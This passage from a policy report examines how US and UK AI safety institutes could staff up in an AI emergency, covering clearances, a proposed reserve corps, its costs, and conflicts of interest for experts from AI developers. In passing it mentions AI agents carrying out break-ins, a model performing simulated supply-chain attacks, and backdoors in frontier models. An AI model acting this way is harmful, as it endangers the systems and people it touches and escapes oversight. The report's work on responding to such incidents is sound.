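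Investigators take 97 of those 243 days, and officials then take another 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance. The rest presumably goes on opening the case and collecting forms. LawAI and IAPS recommended money for more investigators, among other things, but investigations have since sped up, and in early 2026 they were the fastest in over a decade, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*. Halving the average investigation would cut the total to about 195 days, while making the decision within a week would cut it to about 124. The better reform would be to have a few officials decide AI experts' cases as soon as they arrive. There would be few such cases, so this would hardly delay anyone else.

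An interim clearance lets someone start work after a first review of their paperwork. One interviewee said the Defense Department had begun issuing these in days or weeks. Other agencies use them less, and some restrict holders so heavily that they can do little.

The citizenship requirement excludes more people than any delay. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, and 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022 went to non-citizens. Most recent graduates would therefore be ineligible at first, though some will become citizens later. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access to particular information.

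Agencies also often refuse clearances to people who used an illegal drug in the year before applying, including marijuana bought legally under state law. They differ a lot on older use. The national guidelines set no fixed period and tell officials to consider the whole person. LawAI and IAPS suggest shorter periods or standard waivers for specialists the government badly needs, though the law bars waivers for current users. Their proposal seems reasonable, because these specialists already protect valuable secrets at their companies. A consistent rule would also help the many people who never apply because they can't tell how an agency would treat them.

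CAISI can avoid part of the problem by keeping work unclassified where possible, as most of its evaluations are. In a crisis, uncleared outsiders could test public models for the fault while cleared staff handled the intelligence about who caused it.

### From the first call to the first test

Consider a hypothetical professor of computer science who studies backdoors in AI models. She is an American citizen with no clearance and no shares in AI companies. A crisis begins on day 1, and CAISI has made no preparations. The days below are estimates that assume everyone hurries.

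| Step | With no preparation | If done in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Find her and check her skills | Days 1 to 2 | Already done |
| Choose a legal route, write her duties, review her finances, appoint her | Days 3 to 10 | Already done, except for a check against this particular crisis |
| Issue a badge, laptop and accounts | Days 10 to 24 | Already done |
| Teach her CAISI's tools | Days 24 to 28 | A short refresher |
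| Arrange leave from teaching | Days 2 to 10 | Confirm on day 1 |
| Brief her and give her a task | Day 28 | Day 2 |

Without advance preparation by the institute, a new hire would run her first useful test about four weeks into the crisis. LawAI and IAPS say agencies normally need a few weeks just to provide a badge, equipment and accounts, so even if a new legal route cut her appointment from eight days to one, she would still be waiting for these until the third week.

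The clearance would take much longer than anything in the table. If she submitted her forms on day 3 and her case took the government-wide average time, she would have a Secret clearance on about day 95. A critical-need appointment that started on day 10 would have ended by day 70, even with the extension. Under the faculty exception she could work full-time until about day 192, which is long enough to get a Secret clearance but not the average Top Secret one.

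If CAISI had appointed her as an intermittent employee a year earlier, she could have gone through clearance while teaching as usual, then started on day 2 or 3 if her university released her. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 50 people would cost somewhat more than $250,000, compared with about $454,000 a year for one CAISI employee on IFP's model. Finding staff time to choose and train them, and keeping them trained, would be harder.

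### Routes into AISI

Britain's civil service rules normally require open competition for jobs, but they let departments make temporary appointments and take secondees for up to two years without it. AISI can take secondees directly from companies, which CAISI can't do under the IPA. The two employers agree who pays the secondee. AISI can also get temporary workers through an agency or contractor, which adds no permanent posts but usually costs more per day.

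British officials also have several levels of vetting. A Security Check allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material. Regular access to Top Secret material requires Developed Vetting, which is much more intrusive. The five years of UK residence in AISI's August job advertisement match the usual expectation for a Security Check. Many civil service jobs are open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens as well as British ones, so AISI can recruit from more countries than CAISI.

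AISI's main advantage is that it already has secondees and a programme for exchanging experts. Managers who have arranged secondments before know which lawyer to call and which terms a company will accept. A secondment agreement could also set a notice period of a few weeks, so that the institute would have time to hand over the work if a company recalled its people during a crisis.

### Hires that did move fast

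The US government used an existing contract to add engineers quickly after HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, failed when it opened on 1 October 2013. Before the end of the month, the White House had brought in outside engineers, including Mikey Dickerson of Google. Federal law restricts unpaid volunteers, so they went on the payroll of QSSI, a company already working on the site. By 1 December the administration said the site could handle 50,000 users at once.

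The contractor did the hiring, so the government did not have to suspend its hiring rules. Conditions were also unusually favorable. The engineers needed no access to classified intelligence, and they could examine the broken system without a company's permission because the government owned it. An AI institute could use a similar contract but might have neither of these advantages.

British ministers filled some senior pandemic posts without open competition. In May 2020 Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead the Vaccine Taskforce, and Britain began its vaccination programme that December. In February 2022 the High Court ruled that the health secretary had failed to comply with his equality duty when he appointed Dido Harding and Mike Coupe to senior pandemic posts in 2020. The ruling came too late to slow the response, but an institute that expects to appoint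 people this way could avoid the problem by advertising for standby experts in normal times and choosing them in an open competition.

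## Reserve corps and experts on standby

Standby experts chosen by an institute through open competition would already be a small reserve. LawAI and IAPS propose a much larger one for the United States, a National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would be vetted and trained in advance and would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them. LawAI and IAPS think this is the only one of their six recommendations that might be enough by itself.

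### How the National AI Reserve Corps would work

A programme office inside a federal agency would run the corps, perhaps under a National AI Incident Coordinator. It would recruit independent researchers and people from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. The office would start each recruit's security clearance and conflict-of-interest check as soon as it decided to take them on.

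Reservists would be Special Government Employees, a legal category for people who serve the federal government for up to 130 days in any 365. The main benefit of this status is that they could keep an outside salary while doing government work, and they would have somewhat looser ethics rules than permanent staff. The time limit would rarely be a problem. A reservist who had spent six days on exercises would have 124 left, or almost 25 working weeks, and one who unexpectedly went over the limit would keep the status for the rest of that year.

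The simplest option is for the government to pay reservists on the ordinary federal scale during a call-up and nothing at other times. Congress could also authorise a capped stipend or higher pay. LawAI and IAPS want officials to encourage employers to make up the difference between federal pay and a reservist's usual pay, including by letting stock awards continue. Mahmood puts the median pay of software engineers at leading AI companies above $500,000, or about $1,900 a working day, compared with $750 at the top of the ordinary federal scale. In a short crisis of ten working days, a reservist would lose about $12,000, which an AI company could easily cover.

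Reservists would also have job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers must generally take them back after their service. In 2022 Congress extended the military rules to a group of civilians, the on-call disaster workers of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

In a crisis, agencies would ask the programme office for people, and the office would decide whom to send after consulting bodies such as the National Security Council. LawAI and IAPS leave the exact trigger to the law that sets up the corps. That law should set a high threshold, because employers who had lent staff to clear an ordinary backlog might refuse to do so in an emergency.

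A Schedule A exception would let the executive branch start the corps without Congress, but LawAI and IAPS prefer legislation, which could provide better pay and a budget. Agencies that borrowed reservists could also reimburse the agency running the corps.

They compare four possible homes for the programme office but do not choose one.

| Home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige; experience of hosting technical teams | Little capacity to hire people or run operations; vulnerable to a change of priorities |
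| Department of Energy | Many scientists; long experience of working with universities and companies; a role in protecting the grid | Emergency response is not its main job |
| Department of Homeland Security | Legal powers over emergencies and cybersecurity; experience with surge staff | Busy with other priorities; unpopular with some AI researchers |
| NIST | CAISI knows the subject and the people to call | Few staff, a heavy workload and little crisis experience |

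Events since 2025 have made three of these look worse. The US Digital Service, the White House team that LawAI and IAPS cite as a precedent, is now the US DOGE Service. CAISI has lost two directors. FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps has disbanded and its remaining members have been reassigned. Several researchers at AI companies had told LawAI and IAPS that they would be less likely to join a programme run by that department.

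The Department of Energy therefore looks like the best agency to host the corps, mostly by elimination. It also runs its own clearance system for nuclear work. CAISI could still choose the evaluation experts and write their exercises, which would take far fewer staff than running the whole corps.

### The Tech Force Reserve and the White House plan

Mahmood's brief for the America First Policy Institute proposes a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, the programme for 1,000 technical fellows. Its members would be Special Government Employees and work up to 130 days a year. Congress would give the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) $100 million for pay and security clearances in a pilot. The Secretary could start a smaller pilot under existing law.

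The $100 million suggests that members would work regularly, not just in a crisis. At $750 a day, someone who worked all 130 days would earn $97,500. With another $6,000 each for a clearance, the money would pay for about 970 such people for a year. Regular work could suit a department that wants help adopting AI, but a reservist who had already worked 120 days on a procurement project would have only ten left when an emergency came.

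It would also be a very large programme by recent standards. The previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in the year to October 2024, and the latest cohort of the US Digital Corps, a similar scheme, had 70 fellows, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The Tech Force recruits mostly early-career people, at salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000 (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025), but an AI emergency would need more experienced people.

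A June 2026 national security memorandum will establish an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve of top non-governmental experts", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, interprets the memorandum as treating surge capacity as a national security need. The group also says the House Armed Services Committee had recently begun its own effort to strengthen technical staffing, and that policymakers are not going far enough.

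The memorandum is mainly about the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* lists the reserve alongside changes to military procurement, a plan for secure computing and a test range for national security uses. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so unless the rules gave it a share of the reservists, it might have to compete with the Pentagon for them or do without.

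The government is building its reserves while losing much of its technical staff. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers have left under the current administration, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Most were not AI specialists, but reservists would depend on IT staff for accounts, equipment and access to agencies' systems.

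### Reserves and panels elsewhere

Cybersecurity has the closest precedents, and the EU has a standing panel of AI experts. The table includes an American bill because it set out in detail how a small civilian reserve could work.

| Arrangement | Members | Size or cost | Who calls on it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Contracted security firms | €36 million over three years | National cyber authorities and EU bodies, for serious incidents | In place since 2025, so still short |
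| Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit | Volunteers with civilian jobs | Probably a few hundred people, mostly unpaid | Estonian authorities, through the volunteer Defence League | Regular exercises and peacetime help |
| Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act (US, 2021) | Mostly people with past government service | Up to 30 people at a time | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | The bill did not become law |
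| EU AI Act scientific panel | Independent experts | Up to 60 people | The European Commission; member states can also ask for help | Advisory, with no emergency workforce role |

The EU reserve relies on companies instead of individuals. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, signs contracts with approved firms in advance, and governments hit by serious attacks ask ENISA for help. The rules require an answer within 48 hours. If a firm's committed emergency hours aren't needed, governments can use them for preparation, such as training or testing their defences. CAISI could similarly let contractors use unused emergency hours to check and build its tests, which would also teach them how its tools work.

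A contract with a company is more reliable than one person's promise, because the company can replace an employee who is sick or busy. Contracts work less well when only a handful of people have the skill. Many firms can investigate a hacked network, but far fewer can search a frontier model for a backdoor, and the company best able to do so may be the one that built it.

Estonia's volunteer cyber defence unit grew out of the large cyberattacks on the country in 2007, when specialists from banks, internet companies and government worked together informally. In 2011 the government gave the volunteers a formal place in the Defence League, a national volunteer force. Members train together in peacetime, so they know each other before an attack. The arrangement costs little, but it depends on Estonia being a small country where most of the specialists already knew each other. American AI experts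 are more scattered and work for companies that compete fiercely.

The American bill, from Senators Jacky Rosen and Marsha Blackburn, would have let CISA appoint reservists for up to six months. It excluded members of the Selected Reserve, the part of the military reserve that trains regularly, so that two services would not count on the same person. An AI reserve will need a similar rule.

The EU panel advises the Commission on general-purpose models, and its members must be independent of AI developers. It can also send the Commission a formal alert about a serious risk, after which the Commission can demand information from the company or evaluate the model. The panel can therefore prompt the Commission to use its legal powers, which an American reservist could not do. But with 60 part-time advisers, the panel is poorly suited to serve as a crisis team. It would be most useful at the start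 of an emergency, when officials are deciding whether a warning is serious.

### Would the reservists turn up?

A government can order military reservists to report for duty, though their employers have some protection. British employers can ask to delay or cancel a reservist's call-up if it would seriously harm the business, and American employers can ask in advance for key staff to be removed from the Ready Reserve. A civilian AI reservist would be freer to refuse. Job protection would help those who wanted to come, but a reservist could still decide that her own company needed her more.

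The engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov in 2013 came quickly, but their employers were not responsible for the failure. The Department of Homeland Security's Surge Capacity Force, which LawAI and IAPS mention as a model, sent federal employees to help after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The federal government both employed these volunteers and needed their help, so it could release them from their usual jobs.

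An institute that calls up its reservists in an AI emergency may find many of the best ones already working on the crisis for their employers. This would have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, all obvious places to recruit reservists, were investigating break-ins by AI agents within the same few weeks.

A reserve of 100 people might include 40 from AI companies, 20 from testing nonprofits and 40 from universities and other employers. In an ordinary month, 60% of each group might come when called. In a crisis affecting the whole industry, perhaps 10% of the company staff, 30% of the nonprofit staff and 60% of the others would come, which makes 34 people instead of 60. These shares are guesses, but they show why an institute should recruit more academics and retired specialists than it would if it chose on technical skill alone.

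LawAI and IAPS expect companies to resist losing staff when they need them most, yet a company whose model had caused the crisis might want to join the response to limit the damage to its reputation. The two groups suggest public recognition, tax incentives or modest payments to employers. These might persuade companies to let staff join the list, but probably not to release them during the company's own emergency.

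### The size of the pool

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps received more than 14,000 applications for 50 posts, many from staff at companies such as Meta and Google. But as with the Tech Force, few applicants could have investigated a misbehaving frontier model.

As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 people in the United States have the right skills. If half are citizens and a fifth of those agree to join, the reserve has 100 members. Divided evenly among the eight kinds of expert that LawAI and IAPS list, that is about 12 of each. If only 34 members come when called, there are about four of each. A reserve of 100 might therefore be close to the largest the country could manage and still have few people in each specialty. The real pool may be larger, especially if it includes conventional security engineers, who could do much of the work on logs and networks.

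Several reserves could also count the same people. If three agencies each list 100 experts and 50 people appear on all three lists, officials might expect 300 people when there are only 200. In a national crisis, all three agencies would probably call their experts at the same time. Some of the 50 might also be on retainer through a contractor, or work for a nonprofit that had promised to help a company.

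A single register would solve most of the problem of agencies relying on the same experts. Each expert could belong to several lists, but one agency would have first claim in an emergency. LawAI and IAPS cite better coordination as one reason to create a national corps, because agencies hiring separately would compete for the same people. The White House plan for its own reserve makes a single register more urgent.

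### Keeping skills and clearances current

Reservists would stay up to date with AI through their ordinary work, at no cost to the government. This applies most to people at frontier companies, who see new systems before anyone else, and less to former officials and to academics, who may work only with smaller models. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 between exercises held six months apart.

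Reservists would also have to know the institute's tools. AISI has an advantage because its Inspect software is public. A British reserve could require members to run a short evaluation in Inspect every few months. CAISI's restrictions on publishing would make practice of this kind harder.

AISI could start with its former staff. They have been vetted before and know the tools and the managers, so a researcher who had left six months earlier would probably need little coaching. If technical staff stayed about two years on average, AISI would have about 100 former staff to ask after two years. Many would have gone to AI companies, so some would be unavailable in an industry-wide crisis.

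Reservists also need to keep their security clearances active. In the United States, a contractor whose access to classified information has been inactive for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. One classified briefing a year should be enough to keep that access active, and it would also show officials which reservists still reply to messages.

### What exercises can test

LawAI and IAPS interviewed former officials who warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different organisations and may not know who is in charge. They suggest about two exercises a year, with technical simulations followed by a debrief with the agencies. Holding the exercises alongside large AI conferences would reduce travel, since many reservists would be there anyway. Egan and colleagues also recommend regular joint exercises for government, companies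 and nonprofits, and a set procedure for learning from real incidents.

Reserve exercises scheduled months ahead can show that a reservist's account doesn't work, or that two agencies expect to direct the same team. They are a poor test of whether people will come in a crisis, because the participants know the date and their employers have planned around it.

An unannounced call would be a better test and would cost almost nothing. The office could call all 100 reservists on a random morning, ask who could start within three days, and then check the answers with their employers. If 45 said yes, it could plan on roughly 35 to 55 in similar conditions, and fewer in a crisis that involved their employers.

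### The cost of a 100-person reserve

This estimate assumes that each reservist trains for ten paid days a year, at $750 a day. Six permanent staff run the programme, each costing $385,000 on IFP's model of salary and overheads. One reservist in five leaves each year, and each replacement needs a $6,000 clearance. Two exercises cost $250,000 each to design and stage. Travel costs $1,500 per person per exercise, and equipment and accounts cost $3,000 per person per year.

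| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Six programme staff | $2,310,000 |
| Reservists' pay for training | $750,000 |
| Designing and staging exercises | $500,000 |
| Travel | $300,000 |
| Equipment and accounts | $300,000 |
| Clearances for 20 new members | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,280,000** |

The first year would cost about $480,000 more, because all 100 members would need clearances. If 34 reservists worked for 11 days in an emergency, each at $750 a day plus $300 a day for lodging and meals, that would add about $390,000.

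Hiring 100 permanent staff would cost about $45 million a year on IFP's model, more than ten times as much as the reserve. The reserve's budget would pay for about nine permanent staff, who could supply 126 person-days in a 14-day emergency. If reservists who had trained with the team arrived on day three, each would add 8.8 person-days after subtracting colleagues' coaching time. The 34 who came would add about 300 in total.

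On these figures, the reserve would supply more emergency work than the permanent staff if at least 15 of its 100 members turned up. If poor training meant that each reservist did 0.6 of a colleague's work and took up 0.2 of a colleague's time, at least 29 would have to turn up. The case for the reserve therefore depends more on good training than on perfect attendance.

But the nine permanent staff would also work the rest of the year. At 220 working days each, they would supply almost 2,000 person-days of testing and research, while the reserve would supply almost nothing in a quiet year. They could build the live monitoring, test ranges and documentation that make an emergency easier to handle. They could also lead the reservists, since a reserve cannot lead itself.

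A reserve of 100 would be poor value for CAISI on its own, because it would take 43% of a $10 million budget. A reserve of 30, with two programme staff and cheaper exercises, would cost about $1.4 million a year on similar assumptions, as much as three permanent staff. If a third of the reservists came when called, CAISI would have ten extra people, and about one member of its core staff could coach them. AISI could afford a reserve of 100 more easily, but it would probably get more from a list of former staff and a few paid days of training each year.

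## Conflicts of interest when experts come from AI developers

Many of the people on any standby list would work for the companies whose models they would have to investigate. The researchers who best understand a failing model are usually the ones who built it, and the next best informed often work for a rival. Most of these researchers own shares in their employer. An institute that relies on them may produce findings that favour the companies, but without their help it may never understand what went wrong.

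### Five kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | How it could distort an investigation | Main US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The investigator loses money if the model comes off the market | A criminal ban on taking part, unless she sells or gets a waiver |
| A job to return to | Her manager will read her findings | The same ban, because the law treats her employer's interests as her own |
| Loyalty | She assumes her former colleagues were careful | Usually a year away from cases involving a former employer, which the agency can shorten |
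| Rivals' secrets | She learns how a competitor trained its model | Criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets |
| Later employment | She hopes the company will hire her | A ban on cases affecting a company while she discusses a job with it |

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with money better than with inside knowledge or loyalty. An engineer who has seen a rival's training methods can keep them secret and still avoid the rival's failed approaches when she returns to her employer. Loyalty may be the hardest conflict to spot because it can be sincere. Someone who helped design a safeguard may honestly think that something else caused the failure.

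### The criminal statute and its waivers

The main American rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that would affect their own finances. According to an Office of Government Ethics summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of an official's spouse, minor child or employer, or of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison.

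The ban would cover reservists hired as Special Government Employees, the temporary status that LawAI and IAPS propose for them. It applies to advice, recommendations and investigations as well as decisions, so an expert who only ran tests could still break it.

A person on leave from an AI company has a conflict of interest even if she owns no shares in it. Selling any shares would remove the conflict only if she also resigned with no agreement to return. The rule is less clear when she examines a rival's model, because a conflict exists only if the work would directly and predictably affect her employer's finances. A routine test probably would not, but a recommendation to withdraw the rival's best-selling model might, because some of its customers could switch to her employer.

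The official who appoints her can grant a waiver in advance if her interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect her work (Pocket Law, *Section 208 acts affecting a personal financial interest*). Federal regulations (published online by Chan Robles) let the official also consider how sensitive the matter is, how much the government needs her, and whether changing her duties would reduce the risk. The test is easier for members of federal advisory committees, because the need for their expertise can outweigh the conflict. An agency could use this test for a panel of company scientists, but a panel can't do hands-on work such as a two-week search of a model for backdoors.

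An official can generally work on a case involving a listed company if she owns no more than $15,000 of its shares. Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. At that price, a former employee could have kept 140 shares and still worked on an Anthropic case, but few senior researchers would own so little.

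Most of these rules do not apply to independent contractors, according to the government ethics guide *Special Government Employees*. An agency that brings in company staff through a contract has to write its own conflict rules into it. This makes contracts quicker to use in an emergency but also easier to abuse.

### Why people won't sell their shares for two weeks' work

A hypothetical researcher who sold $2 million of Anthropic shares on the last trading day before 30 November to join a government team would have missed a gain of about $318,000 before tax, because the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. Ten days' work at the top of the ordinary government pay scale would have earned her $7,500. The price could just as easily have fallen, but few people would take that risk for two weeks' work.

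Tax makes the sale less attractive. If the shares had cost her almost nothing, she would owe up to $476,000 in federal tax, plus any state tax. Permanent officials who have to sell can defer the tax by moving the money into approved investments, but Special Government Employees cannot. She would have owed tax whenever she sold, so the cost of selling now is paying it years earlier and losing any later growth.

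Some employees can't sell their stock because it hasn't vested (become fully theirs), but LawAI and IAPS note that a conflict can arise as soon as they receive it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, told Axios that employees had to stay six months for their stock to vest. By leaving early, he gave up any interest in the company's valuation. A colleague who joined a government team in her fifth month without resigning would still have that interest but no shares she could sell.

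A reservist with large holdings in the company under investigation would have to stay off the case or get a waiver. An official deciding on the waiver would find it hard to call $2 million of that company's shares insubstantial.

### What happens after they leave

Former officials may never represent anyone before the federal government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read this broadly, telling staff that if they worked on a matter in government, they could not work on it after they returned. An academic who studies backdoors might hesitate to join an investigation if it could prevent her from continuing part of her research.

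Short service avoids some of the other limits. Senior officials normally can't lobby their old agency for a year, but this doesn't apply to a Special Government Employee who served fewer than 60 days in the previous year, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*. After 60 days of service, these employees also face stricter limits on representing others while still employed by the government. The Office of Government Ethics counts any part of a day as a full day, according to its list of opinions, *Legal Interpretation*. A reservist who took a ten-minute call on 61 days would exceed the 60-day threshold after about ten hours of work. An AI company might then have to keep her out of its dealings with the department she had helped.

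Britain relies on its business appointment rules, which require civil servants to get approval for some outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The Civil Service Commission handles the most senior cases, and departments decide most others. The rules are conditions of employment, not criminal law, so a department can do little to someone who ignores them. Secondees are generally covered too, unless they return to their old employer and stay there. Nobody would lend staff who could not return, but the exception means the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by the job waiting for a secondee.

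### Burns, the Army's executives and AISI

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI in April 2026. Transformer reported that the White House removed him on his fourth day, a decision that partly reflected the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

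The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing his onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

Burns seems to have lost the job because his former employer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the government. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Neither Transformer nor Mitchell reported any problem with shares or ethics rules. There was a real conflict of interest, since a director who stayed away from Anthropic's cases for a year would have missed some of CAISI's most important work. But the government could have authorised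 him to work on those cases or given them to a deputy. Removing him within days showed other company researchers that they could lose a government job because of their last employer, however carefully they followed the rules.

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. A spokesman promised "firewalls" between their Army work and their companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025).

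Two weeks later, Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the four would not withdraw from business dealings with the Defense Department. OpenAI had announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony, and Palantir held a $759 million Army contract for AI. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides Military.com spoke to strongly supported bringing in such people, but nearly all objected to how the Army had done it. In July 2025 a political group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, MeriTalk reported.

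By June 2026, when three more executives joined, the Army was describing much tighter rules. A spokesman told DefenseScoop that the officers had to disclose their finances confidentially and withdraw from anything affecting their financial interests. Lawyers reviewed each task, and the officers could take no part in choosing suppliers (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). The Army's chief technology officer said Sankar could not work on any AI programme as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. The Army could give him other work, but an institute that called up an AI expert during an AI emergency would need that expert to work on AI.

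Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI), including Jade Leung and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. AISI presents these careers as a strength but gives no specific rules for how its leaders handle tests of their former employers' models. Civil servants in general must declare shares and other business interests that their position could help them advance. Ian Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake suggests that AISI takes the problem seriously, although one case can't show how it treats everyone else. AISI has also published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models, including that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks.

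### Keeping industry out or letting it in

The best argument for including industry staff is that some facts are known only inside the companies. AISI's knowledge of how developers build their models depends on what the companies choose to share, and Anthropic found its July breaches in its own records. A strict ban on people with industry backgrounds would also have excluded AISI's chief scientist and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety.

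A ban on current company staff would remove few responders in a crisis affecting the whole industry, because most company staff would already be busy. In the earlier example of a 100-person reserve, 40 members worked for AI companies. Excluding them would reduce an ordinary call-up from 60 people to 36, but an industry-wide one only from 34 to 30. However, those four might be the only people who had worked on systems like the one that failed.

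The argument for keeping industry out rests on evidence from other fields. A 2014 study by Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by the advisers who help the US Food and Drug Administration judge new medicines. Advisers with financial ties only to the company behind a drug voted in its favour about 63% of the time, compared with an average of 52%. Advisers with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias. The study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire people who already like their products, but it suggests that the maker's own staff are a greater risk than people with links across the industry.

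American regulators let Boeing employees check parts of the 737 MAX's design on the government's behalf while Boeing paid them. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators reported in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the regulators. A reservist who kept her company salary while investigating the company's model would be in a similar position. Letting reservists keep their salaries makes them easier to recruit, but it worsens this conflict of interest.

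Replacing company staff with people from nonprofits would not end accusations of conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how an adviser in the Biden White House hired staff with ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded. Some critics called this a conflict of interest. Such ties are much weaker than owning shares, but an institute would need to be ready to explain them before criticising one of Anthropic's rivals.

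### Testing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep each company's staff away from its own models. Pham-Kanter's results support this rule, which an official can apply in minutes. But it deals poorly with staff from rival companies, who may want a competitor's model to look dangerous or may play down a fault that their own company's model shares. Two experts from different companies could run the same test separately, which would expose a bias towards one firm but not a bias shared across the industry, such as a dislike of new regulation.

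Pairing each company expert with an independent colleague would catch more problems, but it takes staff that a small institute doesn't have. Suppose a newcomer does 0.6 of a colleague's work and the pairing takes half of an independent colleague's time. Ten newcomers would then do the work of six colleagues but take up the time of five, a net gain of one person's work. The institute could save effort by giving company experts tests that a colleague can quickly repeat, and having its own staff work out why the model failed.

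Letting outside experts advise but not vote does little by itself to limit conflicts of interest. US conflict-of-interest law already treats giving advice as taking part in a decision, and officials who can't judge technical advice will probably follow it.

Disclosure takes little effort and should happen despite its limits. In the United States, agencies must release waiver letters on request, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §208*. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave higher figures than those who kept it secret, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. Officials would have more technical knowledge than the volunteers, but in a crisis they would have less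 time to check the advice.

### The party system in air accident investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, uses manufacturers' knowledge without letting them write the findings. The board makes the airline, the manufacturer and others with relevant expertise "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers join working groups led by the board's investigators and help examine wreckage and establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can submit proposed conclusions, but the board's staff analyse the evidence without them and its members decide the probable cause.

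Investigations that include an interested company can still reach findings the company opposes. After a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing took part in the investigation and suggested that the pilots might have caused the crash. In 1999, after tests that Boeing's engineers helped with, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely made the rudder move the opposite way from the pilots' command. But the investigation took more than four years, and an AI institute may have to advise ministers within days.

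The system's weaknesses are also well known. The board asked RAND, a research organisation, to review its work, and RAND warned in 2000 that the companies most useful to an investigation were often the ones victims' families would sue. RAND recommended keeping the system but using more independent experts from universities and government laboratories. In 2024 the board waited about two months for Boeing to name the workers who might have handled a door panel that blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing supplied the names after the board's chair complained to the Senate. Later that year the board cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information because Boeing had discussed the case with reporters.

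In an AI version, the developer's engineers would run the model, hand over logs and answer questions, while the institute's staff would lead each group and write the conclusions. Company staff could take part as representatives of their employer without becoming government employees, so section 208 would not apply to them and they would not have to sell shares. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack with METR and Redwood Research was partly like this, but OpenAI did not have to let an official lead it.

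Developers are already giving outsiders more access. METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026, then estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reported that Dario Amodei has since called for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. These evaluators would know a company's systems before an emergency and, if someone else paid them, would not depend on it for a salary or shares.

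However, Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. The air safety board can subpoena evidence, and it continues an investigation without a party that breaks its rules. But AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary access, so a developer that disliked how an investigation was going could withdraw its staff and model.

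## Standing investigation teams in other fields

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can continue an investigation without an uncooperative company partly because it has its own investigators ready to deploy. It had 416 staff at the end of September 2025, roughly three times as many as AISI and CAISI combined. It has an annual budget of $145 million, opens more than 1,300 domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 abroad, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

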